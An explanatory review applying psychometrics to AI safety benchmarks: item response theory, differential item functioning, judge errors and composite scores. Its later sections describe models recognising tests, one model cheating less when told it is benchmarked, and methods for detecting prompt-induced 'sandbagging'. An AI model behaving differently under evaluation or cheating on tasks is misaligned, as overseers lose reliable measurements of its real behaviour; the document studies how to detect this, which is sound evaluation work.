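Ai2 also used its item estimates to shorten the benchmarks, keeping the questions that best separated the models while preserving a range of difficulties. With 10% of the questions, the ranking of models on the relevant trait was nearly the same as with the full benchmark. With 50%, it was often closer still. But Ai2 selected these questions from the same benchmarks it had used to fit its statistical model, and its post doesn't compare them with random subsets. Ten percent of the 34,000 questions is still 3,400, and a random subset of that size might well produce a similar ranking.

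BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of hidden responses, compared with 70% for a method that assumes a model does equally well on every question in a benchmark. The simpler method ignores differences in difficulty, so some of the nine-point advantage may come from accounting for difficulty rather than from using two dimensions. A single-trait IRT model would have been a fairer comparison.

The plain average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models by their performance on hidden questions, so an evaluator who only wants a ranking has no reason to use the more complicated method. BenchMIRT is useful for showing which questions in a benchmark behave differently from the rest. Ai2 warns that a developer could use this information to remove the most revealing safety questions and produce a test that an unsafe model would pass.

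All 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier, so BenchMIRT's estimates may not hold for current models, especially on benchmarks that were already nearly saturated, such as ToxiGen (average score 92%).

### Do benchmarks with the same purpose agree?

Psychometricians have two standard checks for whether a test measures what its name suggests. A test has *convergent validity* if its results correlate strongly with those of other tests of the same attribute, and *discriminant validity* if they correlate less with those of tests of different attributes. For example, a new thermometer's readings should correlate strongly with those of other thermometers and less with those of barometers.

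In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied both checks to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, of which 17 test capabilities and 39 test safety. They assigned each benchmark a concept, such as reasoning, bias or refusal, based on its designers' description. They then dropped eight that were saturated or sensitive to answer formatting.

Capability benchmarks passed the convergent check but often failed the discriminant one, because reasoning and knowledge benchmarks ranked models similarly. Safety benchmarks did worse on the convergent check. Many pairs meant to test the same concept, such as refusal or bias, had correlations near or below zero, so a model's ranking on one bias benchmark may poorly predict its ranking on another.

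Desai and colleagues also ran a held-out test on pairs of benchmarks. They fitted one Rasch model that gave each AI model a single ability for both benchmarks, and another that gave it a separate ability for each. The table shows how much using separate abilities improved the predictions' AUC, which is 0.50 for random guessing.

| Pair of benchmarks | Improvement in AUC |
|---|---|
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
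| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

The last row could reflect one trait rather than separate traits for refusal and over-refusal. In a Rasch model, higher ability raises the chance of a pass on every item. If stricter models pass more refusal items and fail more over-refusal items, a Rasch analysis therefore requires two abilities to fit results that strictness alone explains. Desai and colleagues reversed the marks of some other benchmarks to avoid this problem, but don't report doing so for over-refusal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found opposite loadings for OR-Bench-Hard and HarmBench, which is consistent with both kinds of benchmark measuring one trait from opposite ends.

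Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, having the same scoring format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as measuring the same concept did. For example, a multiple-choice refusal benchmark grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with open-ended refusal tests.

This raises a problem for the three factors of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, because grouping their benchmarks by judge gives almost the same groups. Language models grade all four benchmarks on the refusal-strictness factor. A program that searches for set phrases grades both benchmarks on the contextual-harm factor and no others in the suite. AdvBench consists of plain harmful requests, so its content gives little reason to group it with a health benchmark rather than with HarmBench. The contextual-harm factor may partly reflect how phrase matching misjudges certain models.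 Regrading AdvBench with HarmBench's judge would test this.

Safety benchmarks can be well made and still correlate weakly with each other. Desai and colleagues point out that a concept such as bias may have several parts that need not correlate. They also chose broad labels, so two benchmarks with the same label may have been designed to measure different things. Either way, an evaluator can't assume that one benchmark can replace others with the same label.

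### Why some composite scores fail

A *composite score* combines several benchmarks, usually by averaging them. Consider two models with these scores:

| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Model A refuses nearly all harmful requests and most harmless ones that look harmful. Model B fulfils a quarter of the harmful requests but is much more useful for the harmless ones. Averaging each model's scores hides this difference, which is probably what a buyer would most want to know.

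Such a composite is also hard to estimate with a short test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured *recovery*, the agreement between model rankings based on 25 adaptively chosen items and rankings based on the full composite, for models left out of calibration. Recovery was 0.79 for the plain average of these three benchmarks. It rose to 0.96 when they reversed OR-Bench-Hard so that a high score meant refusing harmless requests.

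The arithmetic explains the change. If the three abilities are standardized to a variance of 1, the variance of their average is

(3 + 2 · sum of the three correlations) / 9

The correlations are 0.89, −0.77 and −0.67. They add up to −0.55, so the average has a standard deviation of 0.46. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard makes all three correlations positive, which raises their sum to 2.33 and doubles the standard deviation to 0.92. The models are then twice as far apart, while the noise from using only 25 items stays about the same.

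Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a similar pattern in other combinations.

| Composite | Mean correlation between members | Recovery with 25 items |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, OR-Bench-Hard reversed | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| AdvBench, Health-ORSC | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Five harmful-request benchmarks | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Do-Not-Answer, TruthfulQA | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| All eight, none reversed | 0.10 | 0.79 |
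| Health-ORSC, OR-Bench-Hard, TruthfulQA | −0.16 | 0.69 |
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, OR-Bench-Hard | −0.18 | 0.79 |

Reversing the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard in the eight-benchmark composite raised recovery with 25 random items from 0.65 to 0.82. No item-selection method improved recovery as much on the original composite. Evaluators should therefore decide what a composite is supposed to measure before they shorten it.

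High recovery is not a reason to prefer the reversed score, though, because that score measures strictness. A model that refused everything would get a perfect 1.00. The plain average is harder to estimate but closer to measuring what many developers want, which is a model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones.

A composite score can be useful even if its parts don't correlate, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues go too far when they call composites of opposing benchmarks incoherent. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up five signs that need not correlate. Such a score doesn't measure a single trait, and its meaning depends on someone's judgment of how much each part should count.

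Evaluators often build safety composites without making that judgment deliberately. Five of the eight benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests and only one directly penalizes refusing harmless ones, so a model can often raise its unweighted average by refusing more requests of both kinds. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend that evaluators report distinct abilities separately and justify the weights in any average. Models A and B, for example, could each get one score for harmful requests (0.95 and 0.75) and another for harmless ones (0.30 and 0.70). A short test would then need enough items of each kind to estimate both scores.

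## Do items and judges treat all models alike?

Separate scores for separate traits make models easier to compare, but only if the items and the judge work the same way for every model. Psychometricians call this property *measurement invariance*. An item violates it if models from one group pass the item more often than equally able models from another group, which is called *differential item functioning* (DIF).

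Suppose models X and Y come from different developers and both have a refusal ability of 1. Both are tested on the request for an email that persuades strangers to send money, and this item has a discrimination of 2. Y's developer included few scams in its refusal training, so the item's difficulty is 0 for models like X and 1.5 for models like Y. X refuses with probability 0.88 and Y with probability 0.27. Their abilities can still be equal because Y refuses more often than X on other items.

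DIF is different from one developer's models being safer overall. If X had an ability of 2 and Y an ability of 0, X would refuse this request more often even if it were equally difficult for both, and X would deserve the higher score.

### The Mantel-Haenszel procedure

The Mantel-Haenszel test is a standard way to look for DIF. It examines one item at a time.

1. Estimate every model's ability and sort the models into bands of similar ability.
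2. Within each band, count how many models from each group pass and fail the item.
3. Combine the bands into a single odds ratio with the formula below, where N is the number of models in a band.
4. Compare the size of the ratio's logarithm with a cutoff. (The logarithm treats a ratio of 3 and a ratio of 1/3 as equally large.)

odds ratio = sum of (X passes · Y fails / N) / sum of (X fails · Y passes / N)

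In this invented example, one developer has 11 models and the other has 21.

| Ability band | X passes | X fails | Y passes | Y fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Middle | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| High | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

The top of the fraction is 1.00 + 1.09 + 0.55 and the bottom is 0.20 + 0.27 + 0.45, so the ratio is about 2.8. The odds of a pass are nearly three times as high for X's models as for Y's models of similar ability. But with so few models, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 27% of the time.

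### OpenAI and Anthropic models on HarmBench

Stewart and colleagues applied the test to HarmBench with 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models split into three ability bands, with an average of fewer than four Anthropic models per band. About 20 of the 398 items would exceed an ordinary 5% cutoff by chance, so they set a stricter one. They simulated 5,000 response matrices in which the developer made no difference, recorded the largest test statistic in each, and flagged an item only if its statistic exceeded 95% of those maxima.

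They first matched models on a single HarmBench ability, then on separate abilities for standard, contextual and copyright items.

| Models matched on | Items flagged by the strict cutoff | Items above an ordinary 5% cutoff | Expected above 5% by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ability | 13 | 94 | 20 |
| Three separate abilities | 1 | 50 | 20 |

Matching models within HarmBench's seven topics instead left two flagged items, both about cybercrime. A second method, which uses exact ability estimates instead of bands, flagged 17 items when each model had one ability estimate, two when each had three and five when each had seven.

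Stewart and colleagues say that the drop from 13 to 1 is consistent with an effect of combining different behaviors into one overall ability. Suppose one developer's models are unusually strict about copyright and average on everything else. Their overall ability then overstates how strict they are on ordinary requests, so the test compares them with models that are stricter on those requests, and some items appear to favor one group. Matching models on separate abilities removes this problem.

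But the developers in this example still differ, and the difference now appears in the estimated abilities instead of the items. If one developer's training made every cybercrime item easier for its models by the same amount, the program would estimate a higher cybercrime ability for them and no item would stand out. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that the narrower abilities they estimate can absorb real differences in this way. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, a study of translated benchmarks, avoids a formal DIF test for a similar reason. Language affects a model's performance on the whole test, so there is no neutral ability on which to match.

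The phrase "largely disappear" in the paper's abstract fits only the strict count, because the 50 items above the ordinary cutoff are still two and a half times as many as chance would produce. Some of the 13 original flags may also be spurious. The study's single-trait 2PL fitted poorly, and if the abilities came from that fit, the models were badly matched on ability. With 11 Anthropic models, the test can detect only very large differences, so an unflagged item is weak evidence of equal treatment.

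Two groups of models can differ widely in overall safety without any item being flagged for DIF. In a comparison of 48 closed models with 33 open-weight ones, the closed models passed 77.6% of HarmBench items on average and the open-weight ones 50.7%. Yet once ability was taken into account, no item favored either group by enough to meet the strict cutoff.

### Can DIF change a ranking?

A few items with DIF hardly change scores on a long benchmark. If equally able models from two developers pass an item 90% and 60% of the time, that item shifts the gap between their scores by 0.0008 on a 398-item test and by 0.015 on a 20-item test. The larger shift is enough to decide the order of two close models.

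Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, measured the effect on five capability benchmarks. They compared five model families, including Llama and Qwen, and kept the half of each benchmark's items on which the families differed least at equal ability. They chose these items using models from one set of publishers, then used the items to rank models from a second set. As a control, they drew 1,000 random subsets with the same length and mix of topics and difficulties.

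The overall rankings barely changed (Kendall's τ was at least 0.90). But on four of the five benchmarks, the selected items reversed the order of 31% to 47% of the pairs of models that came from different families and had full scores within one percentage point of each other. A typical random subset reversed 11% to 25%. At 47%, the full benchmark's order predicts the new order little better than chance. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, the selected items did no worse than random ones.

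Part of this effect is unrelated to family, because close pairs within a family also swapped places about ten percentage points more often than on random subsets. The results show that the choice of items can decide a near tie, but not that these benchmarks favor any family, since none consistently gained or lost. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on safety benchmarks, where near ties are common among the top models.

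### Why 192 models are not 192 test-takers

Human test-takers usually answer independently of each other, but language models from the same developer tend to make the same mistakes because they often share training data, methods and even base weights. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use 192 models, the largest set in a psychometric study of safety benchmarks. Of these, 36 are Qwen models, many of them variants of the same release. The HarmBench analysis has 11 entries for nine Anthropic models, because two appear both with and without extended reasoning.

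A formula from survey sampling gives a rough idea of how much information this costs. If n models come in families of m, and r is the correlation between relatives' marks on an item after accounting for ability, the sample is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

independent models. For 192 models in 16 families of 12, that is 91 models if r is 0.1 and only 30 if r is 0.5. These values of r are illustrative, since neither study reports one. But even a small correlation makes calibration much less precise than the number of models suggests.

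Relatedness between models can also produce false signs of DIF. Stewart and colleagues simulated their matrices as if models of equal ability were independent. If an early Anthropic model happened to fulfil one odd request and its successors inherited that behaviour, the test would count several failures from a single cause. Stewart and colleagues warn that this may have inflated their count of 13 flags. They consider DIF testing with small groups of related models an unsolved problem, and cite a 2026 paper by Botter, one of their co-authors, on eight open problems in benchmark measurement.

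Evaluators can reduce the problem by keeping one model per lineage. Zheng and Yang started with between 1,823 and 5,000 models per benchmark and ranked 204 to 673, one for each combination of publisher and family. Safety researchers, with 81 or 192 models, have too few to easily discard such a large share. They could instead resample whole families when they calculate uncertainty intervals, which would make the intervals wider and more realistic.

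### How a judge enters the score

Item response theory usually treats each 1 or 0 as a fact about the model, although it is really a judge's decision. Suppose a model responds safely to a share s of the items. The judge wrongly marks a share f of its unsafe responses as safe and a share g of its safe responses as unsafe. The model's expected score is then

s · (1 − g) + (1 − s) · f

With g = 0 and f = 0.20, two models whose true shares are 0.70 and 0.90 score 0.76 and 0.92. A judge that is equally lenient to both models therefore makes them look safer and more alike without changing their order. The order can change if f or g differs between models. This can happen when the judge searches for stock refusal phrases and one developer's models refuse in unusual words.

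Such errors can look like DIF or like a real difference in safety. GPT-4o, one of the two judges that produced the HarmBench grades, also graded OpenAI's other models. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites evidence that language-model judges favor models from their own family enough to distort rankings, and recommends using judges from at least two developers. HELM does this, but adding a second judge only reduces the bias without removing it. Repeating the DIF analysis separately on each judge's grades would show whether GPT-4o's grades contributed to the DIF flags.

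### What happens to severity

HELM's two judges grade each response on a five-point scale, but Stewart and colleagues pass a response only if both judges give it the top grade. Changing this threshold can change the models' ranking.

Consider two models with the following average grades on four items, where 1 is completely safe and 0 is completely unsafe.

| Model | Grades | Average grade | Pass rate, only 1 counts | Pass rate, 0.5 or more counts |
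|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0.875, 0.875 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A never did anything seriously wrong, and B fully complied with one harmful request. But B ranks higher under the strict threshold, while A ranks higher under a threshold of 0.5. If an evaluator publishes only the 1s and 0s, readers can't check how much the ranking depends on the threshold.

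A *graded-response model* keeps the grades. Instead of one difficulty, each item has a threshold b_k for every step up the scale, and the probability of reaching grade k or better is

P(grade ≥ k) = σ(a(θ − b_k))

For example, an item might have three grades (unsafe, partly safe and safe), a discrimination of 2 and thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5. A model with an ability of 0 then has a 73% chance of giving a response that is at least partly safe and a 27% chance of giving a safe one. The chance of a partly safe response is the difference, 46%.

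The extra thresholds require a lot of data. With five grades, HarmBench's 398 items would have 1,990 parameters instead of the 796 in a 2PL, all estimated from the responses of the same 81 models. On average, both judges give the top grade to 67% of the responses to an item, which leaves about 27 responses for estimating all the lower thresholds. Stewart and colleagues kept the binary model for this reason. Evaluators who lack data for a graded model can still report results at two or three thresholds and list the most severe failures separately.

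### Modelling the judge

Psychometricians have long had the same problem with essay examiners, some of whom are stricter than others. A *rater model* adds the judge's severity c to the Rasch model:

P = σ(θ − b − c)

If θ − b is 1, a lenient judge with c = −0.5 passes the response with probability 0.82, and a strict judge with c = 0.5 passes it with probability 0.62. To estimate c, an evaluator needs responses graded by several judges, and HELM has these. A judge may also be strict only with certain models, and estimating that takes many more responses graded by several judges.

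Rater models measure a judge's severity only relative to other judges, so they can't detect a mistake that all the judges make without trusted human grades. Adding judges makes the grade for a response more dependable, but two grades for one response are not two independent observations of the AI model, and they don't show how it would respond to another prompt.

### How well do judges agree?

The percentage of responses on which two judges agree can be misleading, especially on a saturated benchmark. Suppose each judge marks 95% of responses as safe and they agree on 92%. By chance alone they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

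κ = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here the agreement between the two judges (κ) is 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. At least one judge objected to 9% of the responses, and both objected to only 1%.

Caban surveyed 55 papers related to evaluating AI agents and found that 26 report no chance-corrected statistic. This count is dependable, because Caban and three language models coded the papers separately and mostly agreed. Caban also estimates that 80% of the papers use such statistics wrongly, incompletely or not at all, but the four coders' figures ranged from 61% to 84%. The count and the estimate probably both overstate the problem in the field, since Caban chose papers to illustrate different kinds of failure.

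One study that Caban cites measured agreement between automated graders and human annotators. A program that searched for the expected text reached a κ of only 0.05, while two humans agreed with each other at 0.84. Three language models together reached 0.43, lower than the 0.57 of a single model, so a larger panel of judges is not always better.

Agreement between judges also can't reveal an error they all share. Caban points out that a rule that accepts any answer containing "Paris" as the capital of France would also accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is". The rule would be perfectly reliable in the sense that it would make the same mistake every time.

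### From judges to the whole pipeline

Tests of agents, which use tools and often talk to simulated users, can go wrong before judging begins. Caban proposes multiplying the validity of the tasks, the simulated users and the judgment, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Values of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75 give an upper limit of 0.42 on the validity of the whole evaluation.

Caban calls this formula a heuristic, and it is weaker evidence than the survey. Its three inputs measure different things, so their product has no clear meaning. Caban could not calculate it for any of the five benchmark setups examined, because none had a usable figure for judgment. The task validity input is also doubtful. The value of 0.62 for one benchmark's retail tasks comes from its airline tasks, 38% of which an agent could pass by doing nothing.

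In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) treat a score as the output of five stages: the dataset, the prompt, response generation, answer extraction and scoring, and averaging. They audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions, using ten models, and found 15 recurring kinds of failure. The table shows some of the largest.

| Change to the pipeline | Model | Score before | Score after |
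|---|---|---|---|
| Stop cutting off the response at the first line break | Qwen3.6 | 0.0% | 85.9% |
| Raise the output limit from 5 to 16 tokens | GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 81.4% |
| Accept answers that begin correctly, not only exact matches | Primus-Merged | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Count unreadable answers as wrong instead of leaving them out | Gemma-4 | 100.0% | 0.2% |

Gemma-4's 100% came from two readable answers out of 1,000. In a standardized pipeline it scored 70.9% on the same task.

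These are extreme cases. The median effect of changing the extraction rule was only 1.3 percentage points, and most evaluators would be suspicious if a capable model scored 0.3%. The changes in rankings are more worrying. When Berriche and colleagues ran all the benchmarks in the standardized pipeline, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. The correlation between the old and new rankings ranged from −0.47 to 0.73. The new rankings aren't necessarily correct, since the standardized pipeline also involves debatable choices, including a language-model judge.

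The audit covers tests of knowledge and analysis but not of refusal, where the same faults could be harder to notice. If a bug produced empty responses on HarmBench, a judge looking for harmful content would find none, and the model would get a perfect score. AdvBench uses a program that looks for refusal phrases, so the same bug would give the model a score of zero. Safety evaluators should therefore report the share of empty, truncated and unreadable responses next to the score.

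Software around a model can affect its score too. HELM's data include IBM's Granite models with and without a separate safety filter, and the ability estimated for a filtered version is that of the model and filter together. Stanford AIMS Lab makes the same point about the tools and instructions around a coding agent.

### A judge error that every short test repeats

Suppose a benchmark has 400 items. Model B often begins with "I can't help with that" and then helps anyway, and the judge mistakes the opening for a refusal. Model A doesn't do this, and the judge grades it correctly.

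| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly safe responses | 340 | 280 |
| Unsafe responses marked as safe | 0 | 80 |
| True share of safe responses | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Full benchmark score | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Expected score on 40 random items | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The full benchmark ranks the models in the wrong order, and so does the random subset, on average. An adaptive test would also tend to rank B first, because it uses the same judge and item difficulties calibrated on that judge's marks. A DIF test could also miss the error, because if B's habit affects all kinds of items equally, it only raises B's estimated ability.

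A person who reread 50 of B's responses that the judge had marked as safe would find about 11 mistakes, while the same check on A would find none. Each model has to be checked separately because a judge that is accurate on average can still misclassify one model's responses because of their style.

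## Can response patterns show that a model behaves differently under test?

Rereading a model's responses can reveal a judge's mistakes, but it can't show how the model would have responded to a real user. A safety score describes ordinary behavior only if the model responds to test prompts as it would to the same requests from real users. Suppose a model recognizes 80% of a benchmark's harmful requests as tests and refuses 95% of those, but refuses only 70% of harmful requests it takes to be real. Its safety score is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90, although it refuses only 70% of harmful requests from real users.

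### Do models recognize tests?

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 conversations into evaluations and real use. The models' answers separated the two kinds with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.50. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model did best.

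These figures show what models can do when asked directly, and Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. But some models do raise the subject themselves. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of tests where the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model voiced this suspicion so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

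A model may recognize a test and still behave as usual. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study that found a compliance gap of more than 1% in only five of 25 models, and another that found that voiced awareness of being tested had little effect on behavior. But the more recent *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less on a task that tempts models to cheat when one added line said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed (57% to 53%). The author calls this work very tentative, and the comparison uses a single task.

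Models can also look worse under test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with the same models' behavior in similar real coding sessions. All six did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed what the test was about, but only 22.8% of the time when they mistook the warning for a malicious instruction that they should resist. The researchers caution that they could only roughly match test cases with real ones.

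It is therefore well established that models can recognize tests, but the effect on their behavior differs between models and can go in either direction, so evaluators can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. The two experiments above involved agents doing work tasks, and plainly harmful requests like those in HarmBench may produce smaller differences.

### Scoring a response pattern

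*Person-fit* statistics measure how probable a test-taker's pattern of responses is, given their estimated ability. Psychometricians use them to look for cheating, guessing and careless answers. A student who gets easy questions wrong and hard ones right has an improbable pattern, even if their total score is ordinary.

Armstrong, Stoumbos and colleagues (2007), in *On the Performance of the lZ Person-Fit Statistic*, describe l_z as one of the most popular of these statistics. It takes the log-likelihood of the observed responses, subtracts the value expected at the estimated ability, and divides by the standard deviation. With x for each response (1 or 0) and P for the probability of a pass, this simplifies to

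l_z = sum of (x − P) · L / √(sum of P(1 − P) · L²), where L = ln(P/(1 − P))

L is positive for items the model is expected to pass, negative for items it is expected to fail, and zero when P is 0.5. Expected responses raise l_z and surprising ones lower it.

Suppose a test has four items with the same discrimination, and models A and B each pass them with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Model A fails only the last item, and Model B fails only the first. The last two columns show what each response adds to the top of the fraction.

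| Item | P | L | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | pass, +0.22 | fail, −1.98 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 2.20 | pass, +0.22 | pass, +0.22 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.00 | pass, 0.00 | pass, 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −2.20 | fail, +0.22 | pass, −1.98 |
| Sum | | | 0.66 | −3.74 |

The denominator is 1.14 for both models, so l_z is about 0.6 for A and −3.3 for B. Both passed three items, and because the items have equal discriminations, both models get the same estimated ability. Their l_z values differ only because they passed different items.

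Four items are far too few for using l_z in practice. If l_z followed a standard normal distribution, a value of −3.3 or lower would occur in about 0.05% of tests. On this test, a model that behaves exactly as the 2PL predicts would get a value that low 2.8% of the time.

Longer tests don't fully solve the problem. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, explains that l_z varies less than a standard normal variable when the formula uses an estimate of ability, as it always does in practice. The usual normal cutoffs therefore flag too few test-takers. *Performance of Person-Fit Statistics Under Model Misspecification* found that false alarms can instead become much more frequent at particular ability levels if the item response model is wrong.

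### Person-fit on HarmBench

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested person-fit on 196 standard HarmBench items. They used a system prompt (an instruction placed before the request) to tell a model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The prompt came in three versions: a plain instruction, a persona and an incentive. They applied the prompt to every item, only to items about the kind of harm on which the model was weakest, or only to items containing a trigger phrase.

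They took their cutoff from the data instead of assuming a normal distribution. Of 171 models tested without the prompt, 10% had an l_z of −0.87 or lower, so they flagged any run at or below that value. A standard normal distribution would have put the cutoff further from zero, at −1.28, and this difference fits Sinharay's point about the smaller spread. The table shows how many runs they flagged.

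| Where the prompt applied | Plain | Persona | Incentive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest kind of harm | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| Items with the trigger phrase | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Every item | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 11 of 31 (35%) |

Person-fit statistics detect selective changes because a model that becomes strict about one topic starts refusing difficult requests there while still fulfilling easier ones elsewhere. If the model becomes stricter about everything, its responses look like those of a model with higher ability, and they fit the expected pattern because the evaluator estimates ability from those same responses. It's unclear why the incentive prompt was so much easier to detect when it applied to every item.

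With so few runs, the rates for single conditions are very imprecise. Eight detections in ten runs are compatible with a true rate between about 49% and 94%. The 10% false alarm rate also matters a lot when few models behave this way. If ten of 200 models changed their behavior selectively, the test would flag about nine of them and 19 of the other 190, so about two thirds of its flags would be wrong.

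A person-fit statistic can flag an unusual response pattern, but it can't identify the cause. *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research* lists guessing, cheating and a different approach to the questions among the possible reasons for misfit in human tests. A language model could have an unusual pattern because its developer trained it heavily on one kind of harm, or because the judge scores its responses incorrectly due to their style. An evaluator should treat a flag as a reason to read the model's responses.

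Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the altered behavior "sandbagging", which usually means deliberate underperformance. Their post about the study describes that as the main concern, but their prompts made models look safer. Detection rates for lowered scores may not hold for raised scores. Armstrong and colleagues simulated a 121-item exam and altered 18 of an average test-taker's responses. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, l_z detected 84% of cases when the alterations lowered the score. It detected only 21% when they raised it, partly because fewer of the 18 marks changed in those cases.

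The test's difficulty matters even more. For a test-taker one unit below average, l_z detected 52% of raised scores when the exam's items ranged from very easy to very hard, but 3%, less than the false-alarm rate, when the exam had only easy and medium items. On an easy test, turning failures into passes makes the response pattern look more normal. A saturated safety benchmark is an easy test for most models, so person-fit statistics would probably work much worse there than on HarmBench.

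### Comparing ability with an earlier estimate

An evaluator with an earlier ability estimate for a model can look for uniform changes by testing it again. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a 40-item test and flagged a run if the new estimate differed from the old one by enough for a test of that length to detect reliably.

When the prompt applied to every item, estimated ability rose by a median of 1.69 and by as much as 3.94. The check flagged 84% of these runs, including all 17 plain and persona runs that person-fit had missed. Selective prompts raised estimated ability by only 0.24 to 0.35. A test of 40 well-matched items with discrimination 1 has a standard error of about 0.30, so it would often miss changes of that size.

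The two checks therefore work well together, flagging 94–97% of runs whether the prompt applied to all items or only some. (The post credits this result to response fingerprints, a separate method, but the paper attributes it to person-fit and the ability check.) Using both checks also increases false alarms, because either one can flag a run. Person-fit alone has a false-alarm rate of 10%, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't report the rate for the combination.

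### Response fingerprints

Two models with the same ability usually fail different items, so a model's marks on each item can serve as a *response fingerprint*. An evaluator who has stored these marks can check whether an endpoint, the address through which a company offers a model, still serves the same model. The evaluator sends the same items again and, without estimating ability, looks for the reference model whose marks agree most with the new ones.

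Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to identify the models behind 16 endpoints from their responses, using 500 selected items for each. They counted 14 distinct models among the endpoints and identified 13. The method could not distinguish two catalogue entries, which disagreed with each other on 8.0–9.4% of items and with their own earlier responses on 10.0–10.2%. Both entries probably serve the same model, but nobody outside the companies involved can confirm that from the responses alone.

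The example shows why a fingerprint needs a baseline. Marks can change between runs because a provider sends requests to different machines, the model's output is partly random, or a response lies close to the judge's threshold. In the earlier repeat runs, the median share of changed marks was 2.8% on Do-Not-Answer and 25% on TruthfulQA, probably in part because the two benchmarks use different judges. A classifier grades Do-Not-Answer, while the TruthfulQA judge measures how similar a response is to reference answers and applies a threshold, so a small change in wording can reverse the mark.

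Suppose an evaluator repeats 500 items and finds 60 changed marks. At the median rate of changed marks for Do-Not-Answer, an endpoint would produce about 14, so 60 would be strong evidence of a change. But 60 would be unusually few at the median rate for TruthfulQA, which would produce about 125, so the evaluator has to measure the baseline with the same items and the same judge.

One endpoint's marks changed on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items over two months. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues expected only 2.0% from ordinary variation and conclude that the behavior behind the model's name had changed. The conclusion is convincing if 2.0% is the right baseline for this endpoint. They don't explain why that baseline is so far below the median of 25%, against which 33.6% would be much less remarkable. The marks also can't show whether the provider replaced the model, compressed it to save computing power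 or altered the software around it.

### Is the baseline ordinary behavior?

All three methods compare one set of test responses with another. The item parameters and the person-fit cutoff come from other models' responses to the same benchmark, while the ability check and the fingerprint use earlier tests of the same model. If a model has recognized HarmBench and become more cautious every time it was tested, its earlier ability estimate is also too high, and the check shows no change. If most models do this, the item parameters and the cutoff are calibrated on the altered behavior.

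The experiment avoided this problem because the researchers added the prompt themselves and could use each model's behavior without it as the baseline. An evaluator of a new model would need comparable responses from real use, but real requests differ from benchmark items, and the provider may not share the records.

The prompts also produced a crude form of test-dependent behavior. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not train any model to behave differently under test, and they acknowledge that such a model would probably be harder to detect. A flag can therefore be a reason to examine a model more closely, but the lack of a flag is weak evidence that the model behaves the same way in use.

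### What a short test leaves to examine

These methods need many responses, and short tests are designed to collect few. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeated part of the person-fit experiment with 100 items instead of 196 and got nearly the same results with the plain prompt. They flagged all 11 runs with a change in one kind of harm and one of the 11 with a uniform change. They report no results for shorter tests. If a kind of harm makes up a seventh of the 196 items, a random ten-item test contains 1.4 such items on average, and about one test in five contains none.

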